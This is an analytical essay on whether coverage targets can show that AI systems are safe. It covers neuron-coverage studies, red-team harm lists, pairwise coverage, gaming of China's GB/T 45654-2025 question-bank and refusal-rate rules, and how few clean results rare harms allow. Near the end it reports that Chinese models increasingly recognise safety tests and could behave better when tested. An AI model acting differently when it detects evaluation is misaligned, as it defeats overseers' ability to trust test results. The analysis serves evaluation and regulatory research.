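The evidence supports requiring developers to write tests from the requirements, measure coverage and then investigate the gaps. It gives much less support to a rule that accepts any tests that reach the required percentage. For the first part of the cockpit display, a supplier could have met such a rule with tests that found about half as many faults as random inputs did.

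An AI developer could get a similar result by having a script write one short question for every combination of risk category and language. Like the model checker, the script would leave everything else at its default setting, so it would never test a long conversation or an irritated customer. Tests of the finished product could also miss faults inside the system. If the meal planner's filter blocked a dangerous fasting plan, the test would pass, and the developer might not learn that the model had written the plan until somebody loosened the filter.

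Gay and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, tests that satisfy a coverage measure should be better than random tests of equal size. Before setting a numeric target, an AI regulator could compare the prompts that a proposed rule would require with an equal number drawn at random from real conversations. If the random prompts exposed more kinds of harmful behaviour, the regulator would have good reason to change the required prompts before adopting the rule.

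## Is there anything in an AI system that tests could cover completely?

A coverage target for AI would need a list of things to test that is as definite as the statements, decisions and conditions in a program. Researchers have looked for such a list among the artificial neurons in AI models, and red teams have written lists of harms, attacks and languages. But covering more neurons is only weakly related to finding more errors, and lists of harms depend on who writes them.

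### Every prompt runs the same code

A language model runs on ordinary program code, and an engineer could measure that code's test coverage with a standard tool. The program turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, uses the result to choose the next token, and repeats the process. A request for a soup recipe and a request for a way to poison the soup run almost exactly the same statements in the code. The answers differ because of the weights, which nobody wrote by hand and which come from training the model on large amounts of text.

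A handful of prompts can therefore execute nearly all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *DeepXplore* on 15 neural networks that recognised digits or photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten random inputs executed 100% of the code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them. None of the 15 was a language model, but a language model's code is just as repetitive.

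Code coverage is still useful for the conventional software around a model. If the meal planner's filter rejects any plan with too few calories, a tester can list the filter's decisions and cover them all. But those tests wouldn't show what the model might suggest.

### Counting neurons instead of statements

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons. A neuron is a small calculation inside the network that takes numbers from the previous layer, weights them, adds them up and passes on a single number. It counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a chosen threshold:

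neuron coverage = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x*) ÷ (total number of neurons)

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on test *x*, and *t* is the threshold. (The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text makes clear that one is enough.)

With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that executed all the code covered at most 33.1% of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one photograph classifier. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish a few tests from a thorough set, which code coverage can't do for these networks.

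The DeepXplore tool searches for inputs that activate unused neurons and also make similar networks give different outputs. When the outputs for a picture differ, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the pictures. The tool found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left in one picture but steered right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

However, a tester could reach 100% neuron coverage and still miss many errors. The full set of existing tests covered every neuron in the three networks that detected malicious PDF files, but for each network, DeepXplore still generated between 789 and 1,253 inputs on which the networks disagreed. In three runs on handwritten digits, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it was also set to raise coverage, although they were more varied.

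When Pei and colleagues timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they excluded some layers of the image and driving networks from the total because the neurons in those layers were very hard to activate. A supplier of safety-critical software who excluded hard-to-execute statements from a coverage total would have to justify it.

### What the critics tested

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) questioned whether coverage explained the errors that coverage-guided testing tools found. Their preliminary study found that adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network, were spread throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, while natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, regardless of coverage.

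*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a larger scale. It took two standard methods of altering images to fool a network and added a reward for activating more neurons. Varying the settings produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. If neuron coverage is a good target, the sets with higher coverage should contain more images that fool the network.

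Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, so some of the extra tests may have been pictures that no camera would take. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, though they don't claim it is useless.

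Stricter measures haven't clearly solved the problem. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed four measures inspired by MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with one MC/DC-inspired measure, using 200 sets of 1,000 images on a single network. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images, the ones that fooled the network (correlation −0.54).

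A better coverage measure might still miss what the network never learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that tests can reach high neuron coverage because they share the biases of the training data. If a driving network was trained without images of snow, it may have no neurons that respond to snow, and its tests could cover every neuron without including a snowy road.

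### Neuron coverage in language models

Most of this work used image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried neuron coverage on language models, though on fairly old ones whose weights are public. They ran 5,000 texts that each model had classified correctly and measured coverage at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
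| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

A statement in a program either runs or doesn't, but someone has to decide how strongly a neuron must respond before it counts as covered. If a law required 90% neuron coverage, the tests for Llama-2 would easily meet the requirement at the lowest of the three thresholds and fall far short at the other two.

Ren and colleagues also compared harmless misspellings with ones that cause errors. In one question, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. A useful coverage measure should rise more when testers add the misspellings that cause errors. Across the models and measures, coverage rose only about 0.32% more for those than for the harmless ones.

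Neuron coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of different texts with sets made mostly of slightly altered copies, and coverage ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could use it to detect when a developer has submitted thousands of slight variations of one prompt. This is a much more modest use than deciding whether the developer has tested enough.

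Removing the threshold creates other problems. Neural Coverage measures how widely neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the original tests remain. The measure's inventors suggested counting a test only if it raises the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the result by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so 100% coverage is undefined.

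*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of what happens inside a large language model is irrelevant to safety, so counting every neuron adds noise. The researchers record the model's internal responses to a sample of harmful prompts, then use a statistical method to find the main patterns of variation in those responses. Testers can then score a new set of prompts by how well it activates these patterns. In the paper's experiments, effective attacks raised the score, while harmless or repetitive prompts had little effect.

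That looks more useful than counting neurons, but the denominator now depends on the sample of harmful prompts. If the sample contains nothing about dangerous fasting, the patterns may not include it, so the tester still has to decide which harms matter.

### Lists of harms, attacks and languages

Red teams make that decision openly by writing a list. *ASTRAL* (2025), which presents a tool for generating unsafe prompts, defines safety coverage using three lists, including categories of harm and writing styles such as slang and misspelling. It notes that testers could add languages, because a model may be safe in one language but not another. A fourth list of nine languages, including English, would multiply the number of combinations by nine. If a developer had covered every combination in English, its coverage would fall from 100% to about 11%, with no change in the model or the tests.

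Lists also differ in detail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes S-Eval, a classification of risks with eight dimensions and more than 100 sub-risks. A tester who used one prompt per dimension could report 100% coverage of the dimensions and less than 8% of the sub-risks.

Even a detailed general list can miss local problems. Srivastava and colleagues describe a benchmark, built around a Chinese classification of risks, that exposed weaknesses English-centred tests had missed. Kennedy and colleagues repeat the criticism that popular lists are too general for most red-teaming exercises, since what counts as harmful depends partly on where people will use the system. A short common list makes developers easier to compare, but it may leave out the harms that matter most to a particular group of users.

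### Covering every pair

The earlier example had six risk categories, nine languages, ten types of attack and three usage scenarios, which gave 1,620 combinations. A tester who can't try them all can aim for two-way coverage, in which every pair of items from different lists appears in at least one test. More generally, *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines *t*-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* factors that the tests include. Impossible combinations, such as the image attack on the text-only travel adviser, don't count as valid.

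If every combination is possible, the example has these pairs:

- Risk and language: 6 × 9 = 54
- Risk and attack: 6 × 10 = 60
- Risk and scenario: 6 × 3 = 18
- Language and attack: 9 × 10 = 90
- Language and scenario: 9 × 3 = 27
- Attack and scenario: 10 × 3 = 30

That makes 279 pairs. Each prompt covers six of them, one from each line. The tester needs at least 90 prompts, because each prompt can include only one of the 90 pairs of language and attack. A carefully chosen set of 90 also covers the other 189 pairs.

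Those 90 prompts give very different percentages depending on what the tester counts:

| What the tester counts | Total | Covered by the 90 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items on the lists | 28 | 100% |
| Pairs | 279 | 100% |
| Combinations of three | 1,152 | At most 31% |
| Combinations of all four | 1,620 | 5.6% |

Two-way coverage is a much better target than one prompt per risk category, and testers can also use it to check tests they chose another way. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft missed only about 6% of the pairs. A set of tests for software that encrypts internet connections missed more than half.

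The method works best when a failure depends on only a few factors. If a meal planner gives dangerous advice only when someone asks about fasting, in Portuguese, while pretending to be a doctor, two-way coverage could easily miss it. A single letter can also change a language model's answer, as the "medicwne" example shows, so the result for one prompt may not reliably predict the results for others in the same combination. Rarer harms require more prompts per combination.

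Even full two-way coverage depends on how the tester defines the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about pictures, treats alterations to the picture and to the question as factors. Suppose each can have four kinds of alteration at three levels of severity. If the tester treats the 12 picture alterations as one factor and the 12 question alterations as another, covering every pair takes 144 tests. If kind and severity are separate factors, 16 tests are enough to report the same 100% two-way coverage.

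### One company's own figures for AI agents

AI agents, which use tools and take actions for their users, can cause harm in more ways than chatbots can. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), from the security company Enkrypt AI, divided the risks into seven domains, including privacy, tool misuse and access control. They generated 120 scenarios for each domain, 840 in all, and tried them on two agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, each with four different models.

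Kumar and colleagues set numeric targets for the variety of test scenarios as well as their quantity. They required the mean similarity between scenarios in a domain to be below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means two texts have essentially the same meaning. They also checked that each type of attack made up 15% to 25% of the scenarios in every domain. These measures address a weakness of simple quotas, which a developer can meet with 120 versions of one prompt.

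But the mean is a weak safeguard. If a tester writes only two scenarios, with a similarity of 0.3, and copies each 60 times, the mean across all 7,140 pairs is about 0.65, which passes. Kumar and colleagues also applied the 0.7 limit when generating scenarios and reviewed them by hand, so their own set was presumably much more varied. A regulator who copied only the mean would lose the protection of those two checks.

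The range for attack types also implicitly assumes that there are four, five or six types, because shares of 15% to 25% can't otherwise add up to 100%. A tester who recognised ten types would have to merge some to comply, and one who recognised three would have to split one, so the rule would partly determine the list it was supposed to measure.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced any scenario that didn't produce a worrying response from a baseline agent. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means their high failure rates, such as 65% for privacy in the stock adviser, don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed.

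### Changing the percentage without changing the tests

Suppose the meal planner's developer lists six harms: allergies, food poisoning, drug interactions, extreme diets, eating disorders and infant feeding. Its testers have written prompts for the first three. Coverage is 50%, but the developer can change that without writing another prompt:

| Change to the list | Categories tested | Coverage |
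|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Split allergies into nuts, milk, eggs and shellfish, all of which the prompts mention | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Merge the last four harms into "diet and health" | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Split infant feeding into four age groups | 3 of 9 | 33% |

The developer could report any of the four percentages honestly. An allergy specialist might split the first category, and a paediatrician might split the last. Someone writing a short public summary might well use "diet and health". All four percentages would be accurate, but a parent could not use any of them to judge whether the planner gives safe advice about feeding a baby.

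A regulator can prevent this by fixing the list, as China did with 31 risk types. It could also weight the categories, so that a dangerous drug interaction counts more than a mild stomach upset, but then it would have to justify the weights as well as the list.

### Harms that nobody has listed

A fixed list still can't include a harm that nobody has thought of. Such a harm is missing from both the tests and the total, so coverage stays at 100%.

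AI agents show how quickly a list of test prompts can become outdated. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard evaluations mostly use single questions and so miss problems that take several steps. Someone writing a thorough list for a text-only chatbot would have had no reason to test whether an agent corrupts its own stored memory or runs a tool without permission. Once developers gave models tools and memory, the list was incomplete even if every prompt on it still worked.

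Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem, because users and threats keep changing. They recommend continued monitoring after release and a wider view of what can go wrong, including how the model interacts with people and other software. A team that does this well will keep finding new harms to add to its list of things to test. If it has tests for all 20 harms on the list and then adds five, its coverage falls to 80%. A rule requiring 100% coverage at all times would discourage the team from adding new harms until it had tests ready for them.

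### Where a complete list is possible

The best reply to these objections is that many AI systems do only one job, in conditions engineers can describe. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) applies combinatorial coverage to a system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of coverage to choose difficult tests for a network that recognises handwritten digits.

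An aircraft camera that recognises runways might be approved for three kinds of weather, four levels of daylight, five ranges of distance and two runway surfaces. That makes 120 combinations, few enough to test them all. If the camera encounters snow, which isn't on the list, the system can hand over to the pilot. A chatbot that accepts any question has no comparable list of approved conditions to test.

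The European Union Aviation Safety Agency follows similar reasoning in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks applicants to define the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system should work. They must then show that their training and test data are complete and representative for that domain. The paper states these as objectives and sets no standard percentage like those for conventional code.

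ISO 21448 deals with hazards in cars that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading an unusual scene. Manufacturers following it search for unknown hazardous situations as well as testing the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. ECSS published a machine learning handbook the same year, but the handbook is advisory, unlike the ECSS software standard, which sets requirements.

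Even in a well-defined domain, many possible inputs go untested. The runway camera could produce countless images in light rain at dusk, and testing a few of them doesn't guarantee that the system will handle the rest correctly. The two pictures that made the driving network turn in opposite directions differed only in brightness, and a tester could easily have put both under "daylight". Engineers can divide the domain more finely where they find such failures, but they have to decide when to stop.

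A list of required tests can still set a minimum for a general-purpose model. A regulator could require a company to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, or to run those tests in every language in which it sells the product, without knowing every possible harm. The company could then truthfully report that it had tested everything on the regulator's list, but not that it had covered 100% of the model's risks.

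## What happened when China set numbers for testing generative AI

China already has a list of required tests for general-purpose chatbots, with a minimum number of questions for each risk and a pass mark for the answers. The current version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is the nearest AI equivalent to the coverage figures in the space standard, but outsiders will find it hard to judge because neither companies nor regulators publish the test results and some of the risks are political.

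### Which numbers are firm

*GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a standards seller's page, lists the standard as recommended, which is what the "T" in GB/T means. But Chinese rules require public-facing generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The standard's introduction presents it as support for that filing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

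The main text sets only one number for the model's answers, requiring that at least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks. Appendix A lists the risks, and Appendix B gives the number of test questions, the sample sizes and the refusal rates. Both appendices are "for reference". A company that wrote 500 questions instead of 2,000 would depart from the reference method, but it could still argue that it had met the requirement in the main text.

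The same numbers appeared in the main chapters of an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. It required a 90% pass rate but only recommended 2,000 questions, and a company that ignored a recommendation could still pass the overall assessment. Both versions are therefore stricter about the pass rate than about coverage, whereas ECSS makes both mandatory for its most critical software.

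The 2024 document also had something like the ECSS rule on justifying gaps. A company that used a different method could report that it didn't conform, explain why, and offer proof that its method was just as safe. The 2025 appendix sorts results only into compliant and non-compliant.

### 31 risks and 2,000 questions

A company starts by building a question bank, the stock of test prompts from which it will draw its sample. The bank needs a minimum number of questions for each type of risk:

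| Group of risks | Types | Minimum per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

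The whole bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and the company can choose the topics of the other 870. It could spread them evenly across topics or write them all about age discrimination.

The 2025 version added that the question bank must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text and images. But it sets no minimum for each, so a service that also works in English might need only ten English questions. The company must update the bank at least once a month, but no rule sets how many questions it has to change.

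The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people grade the answers. It draws at least 1,000 again for automatic grading, for example by keywords or by a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers have to pass each time.

A model could pass a test for the listed risks by refusing almost everything, since a refusal contains hardly any of them. The standard therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risk types in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, customs, gender and health. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second, which allows up to 15 mistakes per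 set when the tester draws 300.

These two limits work against each other, so a company can't satisfy both just by making its model more cautious. There is also a sensible exception for specialised models. The developer of a meal planner can leave history out of the questions its model should answer, but must then include history among those it should refuse. Similarly, aviation engineers have to account for deactivated code even though nobody will use it.

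### Passing while failing whole categories

The 90% threshold applies to all 31 types combined. Suppose a question bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 each on terrorism, ethnic hatred, gender discrimination and health-based discrimination. A model that gives unacceptable answers to all 200 of those questions and acceptable answers to the rest would still pass, with 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%.

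The model would be certain to pass only if the company tested it on the whole question bank, which the standard allows because 1,000 questions is the minimum. With a random draw of 1,000, it would pass about half the time. If it failed only three of those categories, it would score 92.5% on the whole bank and pass almost any draw.

A model could get every question wrong in ten of the types with 20 questions and still pass. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of the types with 20 questions, and most people would put encouragement of self-harm or advice on dangerous fasting there. Those 20 questions make up 1% of the minimum bank, so a model that got them all wrong would lose one percentage point, the same as for 20 mistakes about trade secrets. The same problem arises with languages. If 200 of the 2,000 questions were in English, a model could fail all of them and still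 pass.

A bigger question bank can make this worse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions. A company preparing 20,000 could write the minimum for 30 of the types and put the remaining 18,920 questions into one of the political types. Its model could then fail every question in the other 30 types and still score 94.6%. No company is likely to go that far, but the percentage alone wouldn't show whether one had.

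The Journal's figures also complicate Marick's account of teams that stop testing at the required number, because Chinese companies were apparently preparing at least ten times the published minimum. But if the regulator was privately asking for 20,000, the companies may have been aiming for that number instead.

The 5% limit on refusals also applies to all subjects together. In a bank of 500 questions that the model should answer, 20 might be about Chinese history. A model that refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 4%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes some companies' chatbots as rejecting every question that touches on Xi Jinping. Such a chatbot could stay under the limit if few of the test questions mentioned him.

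### Who writes the questions

The company writes its own bank of test questions. Under the 2024 document it could also do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters had to sign the report, which at least gave senior people a reason to care about the contents.

An easy question counts as much as a hard one. A company could fill the health category by asking 20 times, in different words, whether people should see a doctor when they feel ill. Appendix B requires the bank to be "representative", but has no test for how difficult the questions are.

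The standard also doesn't require a company to keep the questions it uses to improve the model separate from those it uses to assess it. The main text suggests using a bank of risky questions to "optimize the model" and then testing again. Suppose a company tries its 2,000 questions and gets 600 unacceptable answers, a score of 70%. It trains the model on good answers to those 600 and repeats the test. If the model has learned only those answers, it could score close to 100% and still fail about 30% of new questions. The company would discover this if it replaced the questions every month, but not if it changed only a handful of them.

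The standard requires different people to label training data and to review the labels, and it requires separate computing environments for training and for serving users, but it has no similar rule for the test questions.

The automatic grader has a related weakness, because a company could use the same classification model to filter training data and to assess answers. Appendix B describes both uses. If the model failed to classify a dangerous diet as harmful, it would leave the diet in the training data and later approve an answer that recommended it. The human graders might still notice if their sample included a question that produced such an answer.

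### The regulator's own questions

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the filing process using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually begins with an ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. If its product is public-facing, it then goes through a much harder process. It submits documents including its self-assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions, and creates accounts so that provincial regulators can try the model before release.

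If the regulators don't like what they find, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. One of the lawyers said a company can't really fail, but could be stuck in the cycle for a long time. By August 2024, 190 models had passed. Bit Wise warns that the sources sometimes contradicted each other and that the procedures kept changing.

Companies don't know exactly what the regulators will ask, so a model trained on its company's own question bank won't necessarily pass. This second test is probably a better safeguard against gaming than any of the published numbers. It is also much less transparent, because outsiders don't know which risks it covers or how well a model has to do.

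Other state bodies have built or are building question sets. In early 2024, an institute under the industry ministry developed a safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). In July 2026, another of the ministry's centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a shared benchmark. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as Appendix A. The centre said that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

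That admission is notable because the centre is listed among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025, along with Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A shared benchmark would stop companies from choosing easy questions, but companies that help write it may see the questions in advance.

### Filters around the model

A company can make its service safer by putting filters around the model instead of changing it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five Chinese chatbots in March 2025, while the 2024 document was still current. They wrote 80 questions on subjects the Chinese government was likely to consider sensitive, prepared each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and put each version to every chatbot five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the chatbot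 and the browser, which revealed text that users never saw.

All five services had filters that blocked some questions before the model could answer, and filters that blocked some answers. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping, but the user saw only an error message and a content warning.

The filters on questions were very consistent, but the filters on answers were not. Counting each service and language separately, services blocked their own answers to 349 questions at least once in five attempts, but did so all five times for only 29 of them. The standard doesn't require testers to repeat a question, so a tester who asks only once could easily miss an answer that would get through on the next attempt.

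Counting filters can change the score a lot. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 30% of the questions and a filter catches four fifths of them. Users would see unacceptable answers to 6% of the questions, so the service would score 94% with the filter and 70% without it. The standard applies its 90% threshold to the model's output before any other processing, so the company should report 70% and fail. It is less clear whether questions blocked by a filter count as refusals, because Appendix B refers only to "the model's refusal rate" and a blocked question looks much like one the model refuses.

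The standard requires companies to screen what users type, and a filter that stops a dangerous answer protects the user whatever its effect on the score. A filter alone therefore isn't evidence of gaming. A company would be gaming the test if it submitted filtered answers as the model's own. Ablove and colleagues studied the public services, so their findings can't show whether any company has done this.

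### Companies that prepare for the test

Most of the accounts of how companies prepare date from 2024. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times, in an article that Language Log quotes, that a special team from the CAC came to the office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so it talked to its peers. It passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", but the whole process took months. The newspaper also spoke to staff at groups that help technology companies through the review.

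A company that hears from a competitor what the inspectors ask might train its model on those questions and little else. It might also use them to learn what the regulator considers harmful, which isn't obvious from categories such as "violation of business ethics". Similarly, an adviser might help a company find its model's weaknesses or just sell it a set of approved answers. The employee's account fits either possibility, and it concerns the CAC's own audit more than the published numbers.

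New questions of the same kind would help to tell cramming from real improvement. A laboratory at Fudan University did something similar when it asked several chatbots difficult questions about socialist core values. ByteDance's chatbot scored highest, at 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 7.1%, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. Eulerpool is a news aggregator, so the figures are second-hand. If they are right, the best chatbot fell well short of 90% on questions its developer hadn't written. But the Fudan questions were supposed to be hard, so the result doesn't mean the developer had cheated on its own test.

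The form of the questions can matter as much as the subject. C-Eval, a set of 13,948 multiple-choice questions that academics published in 2023, includes sections on Marxism and Mao Zedong's thought. China Media Project notes that ChatGPT scored higher on C-Eval's Party ideology categories than a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. OpenAI's models could apparently identify the official answers in a multiple-choice test but seldom gave them in response to Fudan's questions.

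### Did the chatbots become safer?

The clearest signs of change are in political content. A US government memo found more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models it examined, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. This is what we would expect if developers were training their models to pass the tests, though they also face plenty of other pressure to avoid offending the government.

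Many people outside China would call this a harm, not an improvement. The first group of risks includes terrorism and pornography, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, four of the five services blocked their models from answering a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under the standard, silence on that subject can count as safe behaviour. Because a single percentage covers all 31 risks, someone who sees a score of 95% can't separate how well the model avoids encouraging self-harm from how well it avoids criticising the government.

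The rules arguably also reduce harms that most countries would recognise. A company that had never checked its model for age discrimination or leaks of personal information now has to write questions about both. It also can't release a public chatbot until the regulator is satisfied, so it has a strong reason to fix any problems the regulator finds.

But the lawyers and other insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected the regulator's tests to concentrate on content security, the Chinese term for keeping out forbidden material. If they are right, catching harms such as bad medical advice depends more on the company's own question bank. A company can choose easy questions for that bank, train on them, and let a strong score in one category make up for a weak one in another.

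To measure the benefit, researchers would need to ask chatbots the same new questions before and after the filing process, score each type of risk separately, and check that the models still answered legitimate questions. The CAC makes this harder by publishing only successful filings, so outsiders can't see which models needed several attempts or what their developers changed.

Even that comparison would be less reliable if the models could tell they were being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the finding to Neo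 Research, which saw the same ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A model that behaves better when it detects a likely test could do well on both the company's and the regulator's questions but behave worse with the public.

The Chinese figures are even weaker evidence about the most extreme risks. The 2024 TC260 document told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no number of test questions for any of these risks. The 2025 standard dropped the passage, and its list of 31 risks doesn't mention any of them by name. A company could therefore fill every category in the question bank and score 100% without ever asking its model how to make a biological weapon.

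## How much a passed test can show about rare and severe harm

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems by writing varied, difficult questions about every harm on its list, never training the model on them and reporting every result. Even if every answer is harmless, the model may still be dangerous, because tests can easily miss a harm that is rare enough.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

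If the meal planner gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of conversations, one test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, 100 tests would all miss the problem about 37% of the time, and 299 tests just under 5% of the time. Testers therefore say that 299 clean results rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

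Passing doesn't mean that a planner has a 95% chance of being safe. If twenty developers each submitted a planner with a 1% rate of dangerous advice, about one would pass by luck. A better planner, with a rate of 0.1%, would still fail about 26% of the time by giving at least one dangerous answer in 299 tests. A regulator could instead run 473 tests and allow up to one dangerous answer. This would give the same 95% confidence about the 1% rate, but the better planner would fail only about 8% of the time.

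For any other rate *p*, the number of clean tests needed is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean tests. At that rate, a planner with a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice about ten times a day. The 20 questions that China's standard requires for some risks would rule out only rates above about 14%, even if every answer was acceptable.

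### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possibilities: that the harm rate is *p*, or that it is half of *p*. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, starts from the fact that a clean test is slightly more likely if the lower rate is true. Cutting the odds of the higher rate by a factor *k* takes

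*n* ≥ ln *k* ÷ ln[(1 − *p*/2) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

clean prompts, which is roughly 2 ln *k* ÷ *p* when harm is rare. At a 1% harm rate, 138 clean prompts halve the odds and 458 cut them tenfold. A regulator who began with even odds would put the chance of the higher rate at one in three after 138 clean prompts, and at one in eleven after 458.

| Harm rate | Clean prompts to rule it out with 95% confidence | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
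|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The right factor depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who started with even odds, and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at a rate of one in 10,000.

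A clean result on 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Of the eight public sets of test prompts Kaur examined, seven had at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, but the largest had only 2,100, too few to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Kaur therefore considers current benchmarks adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

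The audit considers only the size of the eight test sets, one of which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Kaur assumed both the harm rates and the budget of 100,000 questions. A large company could probably afford to run 300,000 short questions, but it would struggle to write that many different ones and grade the answers reliably. Testing for a harm that occurs once in a billion conversations would take about three billion questions.

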